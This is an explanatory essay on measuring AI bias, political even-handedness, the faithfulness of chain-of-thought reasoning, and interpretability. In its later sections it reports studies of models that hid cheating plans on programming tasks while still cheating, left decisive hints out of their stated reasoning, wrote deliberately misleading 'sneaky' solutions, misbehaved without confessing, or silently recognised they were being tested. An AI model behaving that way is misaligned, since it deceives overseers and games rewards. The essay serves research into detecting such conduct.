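Stereotype benchmarks use questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying text. A typical item might describe a man and a woman leaving a mathematics exam and ask which of them failed. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the woman more often than the man gets a worse score.

Modern models can pass explicit tests of bias, which ask directly about groups, and still make stereotyped associations. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that pass such tests on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They asked the models to pair words with groups and to choose between two people for different roles, and found widespread stereotypes in the answers. Such forced comparisons are good at revealing associations, but they can't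 show how often a model would treat someone worse when it considers that person alone, as it does in many real uses.

A model can also do well on these benchmarks by never distinguishing between groups, even when it should. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew people of varied races and sexes when asked for pictures of historical soldiers and politicians who were almost all white men. A test that rewarded equal representation would have scored those pictures highly.

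In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to test this ability. Some questions are factual. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike gets the law wrong. Other questions require a value judgement, such as whether calling someone a terrorist is more harmful when the target is Muslim. Tests of ten models showed that this ability is distinct from avoiding stereotypes, and that common methods of reducing bias can make it worse. A low score on the factual questions is clearly a fault, but the score on the others measures agreement with the moral judgements built into the answer key.

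### Political even-handedness

Developers also test whether models treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic gives models pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, and has an AI grader compare the responses. The version described in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Grok 4 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

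These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded some of the same material and sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but had not done what the user asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that the company also acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

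*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. An AI grader judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs to be uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and the grader found that models gave more help to the side in favour about 11 times as often as to the side against. Two other AI graders agreed about the topics and the direction, but the share of pairs judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the grader. Nobody checked the grades against human judgements.

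In another part of the study, each model wrote passages for a position, against it and without taking sides. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so an audit in English alone can miss a great deal. However, 88% of all variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so one can learn very little about a model's general position from a single answer.

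Language models can be uneven in what they refuse. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of countries in conflict. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of a question for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) turns even-handedness into a training objective by rewarding similar tone and helpfulness on paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Someone has to decide which pairs are fair, just as someone has to choose the similarity measure in individual fairness. Even-handedness also differs from accuracy. If the evidence favours one side, a model that hedges both arguments equally will score well but mislead its users.

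### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Nobody could follow a language model's whole calculation, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is useful as an explanation only if it mentions what influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made these mentions more frequent at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on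 a harder one.

The experiment shows that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence. The reasoning may still be useful for monitoring long tasks, because a long task may force a model to write out intermediate steps, whereas a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Hiring is closer to the simple case. Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the racial and gender gaps in their experiments, even when the models had inferred a candidate's race from a detail such as the name of a college. A rejected applicant who received that reasoning would find nothing in it to suggest discrimination.

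### Training for legible and honest accounts

Developers can try to make clarity part of the training objective when a model's reasoning is hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. A large model learned to write correct solutions that a much smaller model could verify, while a "sneaky" version learned to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. This training made the solutions easier for people to check. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But the model trained only for correctness was more accurate, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax.

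Honesty is harder to reward than clarity, because the grader may not know the truth. Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave out the plans and often kept cheating. They advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model performs or behaves less well as a result.

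*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two goals. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report can reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misconduct by a version of GPT-5, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The method may work well when a model deliberately takes a shortcut, but it is less promising for a hiring model that responds to a name, since the model may be unable to describe that influence accurately.

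### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, to avoid relying on what it writes. For years, many hoped to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from this goal, which has proven difficult, to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

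Anthropic also shifted out of concern that people will learn less from what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Translating activations into ordinary language has been more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction:

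activation → description → reconstructed activation

An activation is harder to reconstruct from a description that leaves out important information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not written this, and other methods supported the finding. The descriptions can also reveal that a model has inferred a user's sex or occupation. This would help an auditor who suspects that a hiring model has guessed an applicant's sex, although she would still have to show that the guess affected the decision.

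The objective is itself a proxy, because it rewards reconstruction rather than truth. A description could include a false statement that helps the second copy or makes no difference to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that several older methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on translated activations, but Lindsey says such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

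Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to explain these models more fully. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that networks may be much easier to understand than they look. One of his examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cars and cats, a response he traced to a V shape that the two share. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

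Partial understanding can still be useful for fairness. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in the activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was judging candidates. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one, with little loss of performance. An employer could apply the edit to hiring while a hospital left it off, which partly provides the task-specific correction that Anthis and colleagues considered infeasible. The edit makes a model treat matched CVs alike, but real applicants' CVs differ, so the employer would still have to compare recommendation rates among the people who apply.
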